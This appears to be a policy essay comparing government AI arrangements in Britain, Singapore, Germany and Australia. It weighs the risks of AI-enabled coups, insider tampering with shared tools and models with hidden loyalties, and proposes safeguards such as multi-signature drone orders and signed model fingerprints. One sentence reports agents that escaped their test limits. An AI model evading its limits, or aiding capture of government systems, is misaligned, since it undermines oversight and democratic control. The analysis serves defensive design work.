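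In other areas the centre mostly offered help. Departments ran a set of prominent AI projects backed by the prime minister, while the centre supported them and collected lessons (Government Digital Service, *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme*, 2026). Another programme lent public bodies licences for commercial coding tools, including Copilot, Gemini and Claude, for up to six months (Central Digital and Data Office, *Join AI Engineering Lab and help shape the future of digital government*, 2026). Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, thought the centre was too weak. Its chair said in 2025 that he had serious concerns about whether the science department had enough authority over the rest of government (Futurescot, *Poor quality data and legacy IT systems present significant challenges*).

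As the in-house tools close, officials will depend more on a few companies. The government has signed memorandums of understanding with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, among others, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Such memorandums usually set out plans to cooperate and don't oblige departments to buy anything. But Gallagher (2026) points out in *AI only works well if the foundations are strong* that AI also comes with everyday software such as Copilot. Closing Redbox took away one central team's way of supplying AI to government and may have made it easier for a supplier to do so.

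### A new prime minister moves AI to the centre

Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026 and abolished the science department in his first week. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, GDS moved to the culture department. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, took over AI strategy, AI adoption across the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Burnham could start moving staff and responsibilities without waiting for a new act of Parliament, whereas an American president would need Congress to abolish a department.

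He also created an AI Taskforce in his own office. Its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to him, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The announcement puts the taskforce in charge of directing and implementing AI strategy but doesn't mention any power to order departments to use particular systems. Like Jay Clayton at the Super Intelligence Force in Washington, Vallance may be able to get departments to use the systems he wants without that power.

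The reorganisation has also split up responsibility for AI. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*, a profile of the AI minister, calls the result "centralisation without consolidation". Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, notes that the minister now works across two departments, neither of which contains GDS, and that i.AI had become part of GDS. She doubts that moving AI to the centre will by itself speed up adoption, since GDS struggled to change departments even when it was in the Cabinet Office. More than seven weeks after the announcement, it was still not settled where some of the old department's functions would go, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026).

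This confusion would slow down a prime minister who wanted to misuse the government's AI. It would also slow down anyone checking for misuse, because it is harder to tell who is responsible.

In December 2026 the centre took on a small role in military AI. A £180 million programme that buys technology from British start-ups chose Arondite to help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. Civilian officials therefore help choose some of the armed forces' AI, though they don't command those forces.

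### What lies outside the British centre

The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland decide how i.AI's work applies in their areas, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*. The 43 regional police forces in England and Wales buy much of their own technology, and their chief constables make operational decisions independently of ministers. This could change, since a government white paper in January 2026 proposed a new National Police Service and fewer regional forces.

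England's health service has its own central platform, the Federated Data Platform, supplied by Palantir. It connects information from hospitals and other health bodies. The health department has used it for an AI tool that drafts the documents patients receive when they leave hospital (Government Digital Service's *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2025)). The platform is separate from i.AI and would be a much better target than i.AI for someone who wanted medical records.

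Old computer systems keep much of the UK's central government fragmented. About 28% of its systems in 2024 were legacy systems, which roughly means that their suppliers no longer supported them and nobody could update them. The Public Accounts Committee treated this as a major obstacle to AI, because a model can't use data that it can't reach. Adoption was also low, with only 74 AI uses in operation among the bodies that replied to an earlier survey in the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government*.

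An obsolete database is hard to connect to other systems, which obstructs a captor, but it may also be easier to break into because nobody fixes its security flaws. The government has good reasons to replace these systems, and in 2026 it made doing so a higher priority than the AI pilots. It is also developing a National Data Library and a requirement for standard connections that let one public body's software request another's data. These connections could do more to connect British public bodies than anything i.AI has built.

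The United Kingdom lacks a national digital identity, which would make joining records much easier. According to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026), Burnham scrapped plans for one, which Starmer had been introducing across government services. Software can still match people using the separate numbers on their tax and health records, but this is harder than it would be with a single identity.

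### Singapore's tools reach more of the government

Singapore's central agency, GovTech, has far more influence over its government's AI than i.AI has over Britain's. GovTech builds tools for ministries and helps set the standards those tools must meet, according to its *AI and Data in Singapore's Government*.

Its best-known tool is Pair, a chatbot in use since 2023. The number of users has grown quickly, though sources differ on how many there are. GovInsider's *Government's role important to ensure use of AI for public good* reported 55,000 users in 148 agencies in 2024, half of them active. By June 2026, more than half of the country's 150,000 public officers used it regularly, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). GovInsider's *An infrastructure-first approach as key to scaling public sector AI* puts regular users at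 only a third. Even the lower share would be about 50,000 people, about seventy times the number who used Parlex.

A small team builds Pair. Open Government Products, the group within GovTech that develops it, lists eight contributors in one quarter, who together did the work of about seven full-time staff. If half of all officers use Pair regularly, it has roughly 10,000 regular users per full-time equivalent on the team. Other people presumably host and secure it, but a plotter might need only a few accomplices to change what tens of thousands of officials read.

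In that quarter the team also let Pair search parliamentary debates, Supreme Court judgments and legislation. Officials can now use it to check whether an instruction is legal, so a tampered Pair would pose the same danger as a tampered GenAI.mil.

GovTech's other widely used tool, AIBots, lets officials build chatbots for their own work. GovTech's *Public Sector Transformation Awards 2026* (2026) describes AIBots as a project that several agencies share. Officials in different agencies can give their bots different documents and instructions, so a mistake in one bot needn't spread to the rest, but a compromise of the shared platform could still affect them all.

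GovTech has a security layer for AI agents that applies whichever tool an agency chooses. It stops agents from deleting files or emailing people outside the government, and limits how many people they can email at once, according to GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents*. This would limit the harm from a bad supplier, because changing the model's answers wouldn't be enough to bypass the restrictions. But whoever controls the layer could relax them for every agency. The planned registry of agents would help investigators identify which agents exist, if people outside GovTech could read it.

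Singapore's agencies also run many of their systems on commercial clouds through a service that GovTech manages. The cloud companies supply the computers, and the shared service handles security and access rules. An agency that buys from Amazon and another that buys from Microsoft may therefore rely on the same GovTech administrators.

### Data sharing and political power in Singapore

Singapore's Public Sector (Governance) Act 2018 lets ministers direct public bodies to share data for purposes such as planning policies and delivering services. American privacy law, by contrast, forbids most sharing, with listed exceptions. The Singapore act also makes it a crime for officials to disclose or use the data without authority. These criminal penalties deter corrupt officials, but they do little to restrain a minister who can provide the authority.

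During the pandemic, Singapore's government promised to use data from its contact-tracing programme, TraceTogether, only for tracing infections. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, and had done so in a murder case. Public criticism led Parliament to pass a law limiting police use to serious crimes such as murder and kidnapping.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, announced a National AI Council in his February 2026 budget speech and said that he would chair it. His People's Action Party has governed since 1959 and won 87 of the 97 elected seats in 2025, well above the two-thirds of Parliament that most constitutional amendments require.

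Any test for capture is therefore hard to apply to Singapore. A leader whose party can change the law has less need to seize power unlawfully, and the absence of a self-coup doesn't show how much power he already has. A rogue engineer at GovTech would be easier to judge, because she would be breaking the law and would have no majority in Parliament to change it. The shared tools would also give her a much wider reach than a counterpart at i.AI in Britain would have.

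### Germany's police states and their common supplier

Germany set up a federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation in May 2025. Other federal ministries need its consent for major IT spending, with exceptions in areas such as defence and intelligence. This requirement resembles GDS's power to block purchases. The requirement doesn't extend to the sixteen states, which have their own administrations and run most of the police.

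Hesse began using Palantir software to search across its police databases in 2017. North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria later bought versions, and Baden-Württemberg signed a contract in 2025. Hesse's system, hessenDATA, can find links between people, addresses and vehicles in records that the police would otherwise have to search one by one. The records can include victims and witnesses as well as suspects.

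In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the laws that allowed such analysis in Hesse and Hamburg. It held that combining existing records can reveal new and intimate facts about a person, so the analysis itself interferes with a constitutional right to control one's personal data, even if the police collected every record lawfully. The court didn't ban the technology, but it required the police to have a stronger reason for using software that can search more deeply. Neither law set a high enough threshold for using such software to prevent crimes, so the court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September to replace its own.

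The ruling reached beyond the two states because every German legislature has to follow the same constitution. In this respect a single central body, the court, protected people better than sixteen states choosing separately would have. It was also slow, ruling only after Hesse's police had been using their system for more than five years.

States with separate police forces can still share a supplier. In 2022, Bavaria negotiated a framework contract with Palantir that other German police forces could join without running their own tenders. A mutinous police chief in Munich couldn't give orders in Frankfurt, but a Palantir insider might be able to tamper with software that several states use. The police run the software on their own servers, which would make it harder for the insider to change every copy at once.

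Germany's history also shows how a national leader can overcome a federation. In July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used an emergency decree to remove the government of Prussia, which had about three-fifths of Germany's population and the country's largest police force. Prussia's ministers protested and went to court but didn't resist by force. The court later found part of the takeover unlawful but left Papen's officials in control of the administration. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the national government already controlled the Prussian police, and Hermann Göring used them against the Nazis' opponents.

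Prussia's police were a separate force under separate command, which is close to what De Bruin requires of a counterweight, but the national government took them over with a single order. Germany's current constitution still lets the federal government direct state police if a state can't or won't deal with a threat to the democratic order. The federal government must stop if the Bundesrat, the chamber where state governments vote, demands it. The states can therefore resist together, but only if a majority of their votes supports it and the federal government obeys.

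### Australia's central platform and a failure inside one agency

Australia's federal government has a central platform, GovAI, under its Department of Finance. Public servants can learn about AI there, and agencies can use it to develop their own tools. In November 2025 the government announced plans for a chatbot, GovAI Chat, that would eventually be open to staff across the federal public service. A separate federal policy sets rules for how most national agencies use AI but exempts defence and the intelligence agencies.

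GovAI resembles USAi in the United States because it serves many agencies at one level of a federation. Australia's six states run most of its police, schools and hospitals. New South Wales, for example, built a chatbot for its own schools. Someone who captured GovAI wouldn't gain control of these state systems, but the federal government could still pressure the states, because it collects about four-fifths of the country's taxes and can attach conditions to the money it gives them.

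An older Australian system shows that a federation offers little protection when one national agency can act alone. From 2015 the federal government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments. Software compared people's benefit records with tax data. Where someone hadn't explained a difference, it spread their annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt. A student who worked only in the summer could therefore appear to have earned money while claiming benefits in the winter.

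Robodebt was unlawful, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that its method had no legal basis. It ran for more than four years, until 2019, and made demands on hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme is evidence against relying too heavily on a professional civil service, because it continued even though officials had the legal advice they needed to object. However, it used simple arithmetic rather than AI, and it wasn't an attempt to seize power. The states' separate systems were irrelevant because the federal government already held both sets of records.

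### The same questions in four countries

| | United Kingdom | Singapore | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the AI? | i.AI, departments and companies | GovTech, agencies and companies | Federal and state bodies, and companies | Finance through GovAI, agencies, states and companies |
| Who can compel its use? | Ministers, each in their own department | Ministers, who can direct public bodies | Federal ministers and state governments, each in their own area | Federal and state governments, each in their own area |
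| Who holds the data? | Departments, police forces and health bodies | Agencies, which ministers can direct to share | Federal and state bodies; states hold most police data | Federal and state bodies |
| Who can switch it off? | Whoever runs the tool, or its supplier | GovTech for shared tools | Whoever runs it; courts can remove its legal basis | Finance for GovAI; agencies and states for their own tools |
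| Who oversees it? | Parliament, auditors, the data regulator and courts | Parliament, auditors and courts | Federal and state parliaments, data regulators and courts | Federal and state parliaments, auditors and courts |

Britain and Singapore both have a central unit, but they differ so much in the first four rows that the label isn't very informative. The important figure for an insider is how much of the government's work passes through the tools she can change. By that measure, Singapore's GovTech is a far better place to start than Britain's i.AI, and Germany's shared police supplier may be better than either for someone interested in coercion.

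A head of government faces different obstacles. A British prime minister can dismiss any minister, and so can direct much of the government without owning a central AI platform. But the prime minister needs the confidence of the House of Commons to stay in office, and the governing party can replace its leader without a general election. A German chancellor also depends on parliament and cannot dismiss a state's interior minister.

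Courts can sometimes intervene quickly. In September 2019 Boris Johnson's government suspended the British Parliament for five weeks. The Supreme Court ruled this unlawful two weeks later, and MPs returned the next day. That result depended on Johnson's willingness to obey and on parliamentary officials being ready to reopen the building, not on the number of government computer systems. British courts can't strike down acts of Parliament, so a prime minister with a loyal majority could also have asked Parliament to change the law.

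Parliament can draw attention to changes in AI policy even when it can't block them. Members of the House of Lords immediately questioned the government about the end of the science department (Saran's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026)). In September a Commons committee asked the AI minister about OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Officials who doubt an order are more likely to speak up when someone outside their department is asking questions. They also need to understand the system they are questioning, but DSIT told MPs that digital and data specialists made up only about 5% of the civil service, against a target of 10% by 2030.

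This evidence weakens the case that a central unit makes capture easier, but a weak unit can become powerful. Its tools can spread, departments can come to rely on temporary licences, and a new leader can give an advisory team authority it lacked before. Burnham took only days to bring AI strategy into his own office. If departments had already been doing their work on a single i.AI platform, the same decision would have given the people around him control over much more.

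### Four countries without an AI-enabled coup

None of these governments has suffered an AI-enabled coup, but this is very weak evidence that their arrangements are safe. If each of the four countries had a 5% chance of such a coup every year, independently of the others, there would still be a 54% chance of seeing none in three years.

We would also struggle to notice a large difference in risk between them. If the annual risk of a coup were 10% in each of the two unitary states and 1% in each of the two federations, there would still be a 50% chance of seeing no coup in any of the four over those three years. These rates are invented and far higher than anyone should expect for rich, stable countries. With realistic rates, we would learn even less from a decade without a coup.

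Pair and GovAI help officials write and search, and nobody could use them to replace an army or a police force. A safe record with such tools doesn't predict what would happen with AI that could do soldiers' and officials' jobs.

Four countries are also too few to separate the effect of federalism from that of their other differences. Singapore is a city-state with one dominant party, and Germany rebuilt its constitution after a dictatorship. Even if one of the four had a coup, we couldn't tell whether its AI arrangements were to blame. The record so far would also look the same if someone had already hidden a loyalty in a model that one of these governments uses.

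## The case for consolidation, and ways to share systems while dividing control

Dividing government AI among agencies has drawbacks that appear every year in budgets and breach reports, while no one can point to a coup it has prevented. Separate agencies pay different prices for the same software, and some have far fewer skilled people to defend it. Armies that rulers have divided to prevent coups also tend to fight badly. Keeping systems separate is justified only if the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

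### What separate buying costs

Federal agencies spent more than $495 billion on common products and services in the 2024 fiscal year, according to GAO's *Government Contracting* (2025), and less than 20% of such spending goes through GSA. A working group once found that agencies were buying hundreds of types of computer when five standard types would have met nearly 80% of their needs. GAO's *Information Technology* (2020) reports that some agencies have signed two contracts with the same company for the same services.

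A single buyer can find such duplicates and bargain for a bigger discount. Patrick Newbold, the technology chief of the federal Medicare agency, asked whether anyone would rather have 50 agencies negotiate for similar services than have one do it, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. GAO found that leading companies save 10 to 20% of their purchasing costs by coordinating what they buy. At that rate, the government would save roughly $40 billion to $80 billion a year on the common spending that bypasses GSA. This estimate is probably too high, since agencies already get discounts on some of that spending. OMB reports savings of $111 billion since 2014, or about $10 billion a year.

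The claims for AI are newer and weaker. GSA's *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year* credits the programme with discounts of up to 90%. Claimed savings had passed $1.6 billion by August 2026, according to Robles's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (2026). A GSA official put the savings from the AI offers alone at $1.4 billion, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, so they seem to account for most of the total.

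GSA officials told MeriTalk that the savings had come largely through cost avoidance, which usually means paying less than an expected price, rather than less than the agency paid before. Suppose an agency that has never had a chatbot pays $1 for a year's access for its staff, when the list price is $10 million. GSA could record a saving of nearly $10 million, although the agency is spending $1 more than the year before.

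No outside auditor seems to have confirmed any of the OneGov totals. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2026 Audit Plan* included a check on whether GSA calculates them accurately, but none of the reports the office listed between late August and mid-November 2026 is about OneGov. The totals call for some caution because the same office had found that GSA used "flawed methodologies" to declare an earlier price-reporting programme a success, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s newly expanded acquisition data reporting program is riddled with ‘shortcomings’*.

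The introductory prices are also ending. In September, OpenAI replaced its flat fee with a discount on usage (Robles, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*, 2026). Since October, Anthropic has offered 40% off usage charges (Wilkinson, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026). These may still be good prices, but the bills will grow as staff come to rely on the tools.

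The evidence is similar for shared services such as payroll and cybersecurity. OMB estimated in 2019 that sharing them could save between $1.25 billion and $7.5 billion of the $25 billion a year that agencies spent on them. Agencies told GAO they had seen benefits, but GAO's *Federal Shared Services* (2026) found no comprehensive data on how well the services were meeting agencies' needs. GAO's audits therefore support the claim that separate buying wastes money, but they do not show how much of that money a central AI buyer has saved.

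### One repair instead of forty

Suppose a company announces a flaw in software that forty agencies run separately. Each agency has to test and install the repair. If each has a 90% chance of doing this within a week, the chance that all forty do is about 1.5%. If they use one shared service, a single team can fix the flaw for all of them. That team can also spot an attacker who moves from one agency to the next. A small agency may have only one or two security specialists, and may take months to replace one who leaves.

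AI strengthens this argument. If attackers can use AI to find and exploit flaws within hours, an agency that takes weeks to install patches will be exposed far more often.

OPM, the federal personnel office, shows how badly a separate agency can fail to protect its data. Its inspector general had warned for years about weak security. In November 2014 he reported that 11 of its 47 major systems were running without valid security authorisation, and suggested that the director consider shutting them down. Hackers had already got in using a contractor's stolen password. American officials suspected they were working for China. By the time OPM found them in April 2015, they had taken background-check records covering 21.5 million people, along with 5.6 million sets of fingerprints.

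A competent shared service might well have kept the intruders out. But the theft was so large because OPM was itself a central provider that ran background checks for most of the government. The CIA did its own checks and kept those files elsewhere.

A central provider isn't always well defended either. By October 2025, GSA's technology office had lost 40% of its staff, and the unit that provides digital services to other agencies had lost 67%, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of GSA’s Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The inspector general had also found that GSA had no process for removing retired software robots' access. If forty agencies moved onto a service like this, they would depend on a single repair team and might wait a long time for repairs.

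### One update, nine agencies

In 2020, hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helped organisations monitor their networks. They hid malicious code in Orion's updates, which SolarWinds then signed and distributed. About 18,000 customers installed them. The hackers picked a much smaller number of these customers to break into further, including the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments and six other federal agencies.

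These agencies had separate heads, contracts and networks, but the same supplier's update reached them all. The code got in through prompt updating, one of the main things a central security team would insist on. The government's central intrusion detection system, Einstein, mainly looked for known threats and missed this one. FireEye, a private security company, discovered the attack that December, about nine months after the first bad updates. Central authority was more useful after the discovery, because Homeland Security could order every civilian agency to disconnect Orion at once.

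The two breaches suggest different risks. Suppose each of twenty separate agencies has a 10% chance of a serious breach in a year, while a well-run shared service has a 3% chance. An average of two agencies a year would be breached with separate systems, compared with 0.6 under the shared service, where a breach is less likely but affects all twenty. If the harm adds up across agencies, as it roughly does with leaked records, sharing causes less than a third of the expected harm.

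But a captor may need to control many agencies at once. The chance of capturing more than half in the same year is 3% with the shared service and less than one in a million with separate systems. The second figure is too low because it assumes that breaches are unrelated, and SolarWinds showed that they can be linked. Even so, sharing can lower the average harm while making the worst outcome much more likely.

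This second risk should grow faster as AI gains authority to act. If the agents that can stop payments, open investigations or direct drones all ran on one service, whoever compromised it could do all three at once. Weak agencies would become more dangerous too, but a breach at one would be limited to what its own agents were allowed to do. The case for consolidation is therefore strongest for office software and weakest for systems that can withhold people's money, arrest them or shoot them.

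### What dividing an army costs in war

De Bruin found that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed, but it also seems to make armies worse at fighting other countries. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt tested this in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (2011). They measured how far each country had divided its ground forces with the same formula used for the effective number of suppliers, so a country with an army of 80,000 and a separate guard of 20,000 has about 1.5 effective forces. Countries that had divided their forces more than their opponents did tended to perform worse in battle.

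Pilster and Böhmelt argue that dividing an army to prevent coups weakens leadership and initiative and makes it harder for units to work together. Their data can't completely rule out other causes, since a ruler who fears a coup may have a weak army for other reasons.

Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) better isolates the cause by comparing units within the same country. Early in Iraq's war with Iran, Saddam Hussein promoted officers for loyalty, restricted their training and kept many decisions for himself. His army did poorly despite having better equipment. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he relaxed these controls for part of the army, particularly the Republican Guard. In 1988 Iraqi forces retook Faw in less than two days.

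Many of the practices that Talmadge blames are forms of central control. Rulers who feared coups made officers wait for orders from the top and discouraged units from talking to each other. Her evidence therefore supports letting units share data directly, which is one part of military consolidation. It does not support a network that lets a president bypass his commanders, and it suggests that his forces would fight worse if he did.

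A modern American division with incompatible software is also very different from an Iraqi division under a suspicious dictator. Incompatible software slows units down, but it doesn't lead to bad officers being promoted or stop soldiers from training. Keeping AI systems separate may weaken the military less than these studies suggest, especially if commanders can still share a common picture of the battle.

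### Sharing the system and dividing control of it

Governments can share the expensive parts of their AI systems and still divide the powers that anyone attempting capture would want, so they don't have to choose between one system and forty.

| Design | Captor it hinders most | Main cost | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared hosting with agency-held keys | An insider at the host | Staff to manage the keys, and lost data if they lose one | The agency's head, or OMB |
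| Several suppliers for critical functions | An insider at one supplier | Running and testing more than one model | The officials who buy the models |
| Approval of changes by two bodies | A rogue administrator or a faction in one body | Slower repairs | Anyone who commands both bodies |
| Logs that inspectors and legislators can read | All three, if readers act on what they find | Privacy risks and expert reviewers | The platform's operator, or a president who fires inspectors |
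| A right for agencies to leave | An insider at the platform or supplier | Smaller discounts and a spare system | OMB, the president, or Congress through budget cuts |

With agency-held keys, agencies share computers but each encrypts its own records, which the platform can unlock only through that agency's equipment. If the Labor Department suspects tampering, it can refuse to unlock its stored records, leaving them unreadable on the platform, without GSA's agreement. But a model can't ordinarily read encrypted text, so while it summarises a file, an unencrypted copy is in the host's memory, where a skilled insider might get at it. Some processors can isolate that memory, though the agency then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

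An agency could use several suppliers for a critical function by having two developers' models review each security alert and a person examine any disagreement. This would roughly double the cost of running the models, and both models would still make some of the same errors, so it makes more sense for security alerts and large payments than for drafting letters. Agencies may not have many suppliers to choose from. GAO's *Federal Software Licenses* (2024) found that ten vendors accounted for the majority of the most widely used licences at 24 agencies.

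Joint approval of changes can build on Forethought's proposal to take a digital fingerprint of a model right after training and keep copies in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and altering even one weight changes it. A platform could refuse to run a model unless GSA and a separate testing body had both signed its fingerprint. An administrator who altered the model would then need an accomplice at the testing body. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal a loyalty that somebody had trained into the model earlier.

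Waiting for a second signature could delay an urgent repair. Letting either body take powers away from a model immediately, while requiring both to approve new ones, would help. That rule wouldn't restrain a president who commands both bodies. Giving Congress one of the signatures would probably be unconstitutional, because in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't give executive decisions to an official it can remove.

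Congress can still read logs of AI use. Forethought recommends reviewing them over time because some misuse is visible only across many sessions. For example, one request for a judge's tax file might be routine, but forty requests about different judges in a week would be alarming. Forethought also recommends that AI systems alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. Immediately sending copies of the logs to inspectors and legislators would make it harder for an administrator to delete the evidence.

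Good logs have already exposed a breach of a shared service. In June 2023, State Department analysts noticed odd access to the department's email. Hackers had used a stolen Microsoft key to forge log-ins at State and other organisations. State could see the access because it paid for detailed logs that many other customers didn't have. But logs can expose private or classified information, and legislators from the president's party may not want to look at them.

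An agency can use its right to leave a shared system only if it can take its data with it and has people who can run a replacement. OneGov preserves this right in some ways. Anthropic's offer has no minimum purchase, and the GSA official said that some agencies had used the deals to negotiate their own contracts. But a presidential order in March 2025 put GSA in charge of ten categories of government-wide contracts, worth $488.9 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. The inspector general thought GSA would have to do 20 times as much buying and might need to take contracting staff from other agencies. An agency that lost those staff could be unable to leave, even if it still had the right to.

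Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still expects them to help, because a leader couldn't remove some of them alone and would find it harder to justify scrapping the ones that impose little burden. A leader might also never consider a coup if he didn't see an easy opportunity.

### Who commands autonomous weapons

Forethought's first option for keeping any one person from controlling too many autonomous weapons is to divide the weapons into small groups under different officers. If a hundred lieutenants each command 20 drones, a general who wants half of the drones has to persuade fifty lieutenants. This keeps the existing chain of command and some of the protection that human soldiers provide. But a plotter who needs only 60 drones to surround a television station has to find only three willing lieutenants among the hundred.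 Coordinating the drones through a hundred people would also be slow in a fast battle.

The other option is a large group of weapons whose orders need several approvals. Bigger changes in objectives could require more people to agree, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Once the weapons had an order, they could coordinate at full speed. Getting approval would cause delay before the battle, when there is more likely to be time for it.

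Forethought more tentatively proposes a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to respond to any domestic insurrection. It wants many independent groups to test such rules for dangerous exceptions before anyone deploys the weapons. For example, a president might get around the ban by describing protesters as foreign invaders.

Suppose a fleet of 2,000 drones accepts a major order only if three of five officials sign it. Each official has a 20% chance of approving an unlawful order, independently of the others. The chance that at least three approve is 5.8%, compared with 20% if one official decides alone. This rule needn't obstruct lawful orders. If each official has a 90% chance of being reachable and approving a lawful order, at least three will do so 99% of the time. If all five had to approve, lawful orders would go through only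 59% of the time.

Suppose the president can replace any of the five officials with someone who will always approve. Replacing one raises the chance that the unlawful order gets through to 18%, replacing two raises it to 49%, and replacing three makes it certain. He may not need to replace anyone, because if fear of dismissal raises each official's chance of approving to 50%, the order gets through half the time. The drones would still check for three signatures, but these would no longer represent three independent decisions.

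A leader can replace officials very quickly. In October 1973, Richard Nixon wanted to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused and left. The next in line, Robert Bork, fired Cox the same evening. The public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, but a coup could be over before an outcry had any effect.

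The drones' software could slow this down by accepting a new official's signature only after 30 days, and only if three of the current officials had approved the appointment. If the president fired three of them, the remaining two couldn't authorise a major order or approve successors, so he would have blocked the fleet from carrying out major orders but wouldn't have gained control of it. Software updates would also need three signatures, since otherwise an engineer could remove the check.

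This protection creates a serious military weakness, because an enemy could disable the fleet by killing three of the officials. A court could have the power to approve emergency replacements, but it might take too long during an attack. A president would probably also argue that the 30-day delay interferes with his power as commander-in-chief, and it is unclear whether the courts would agree.
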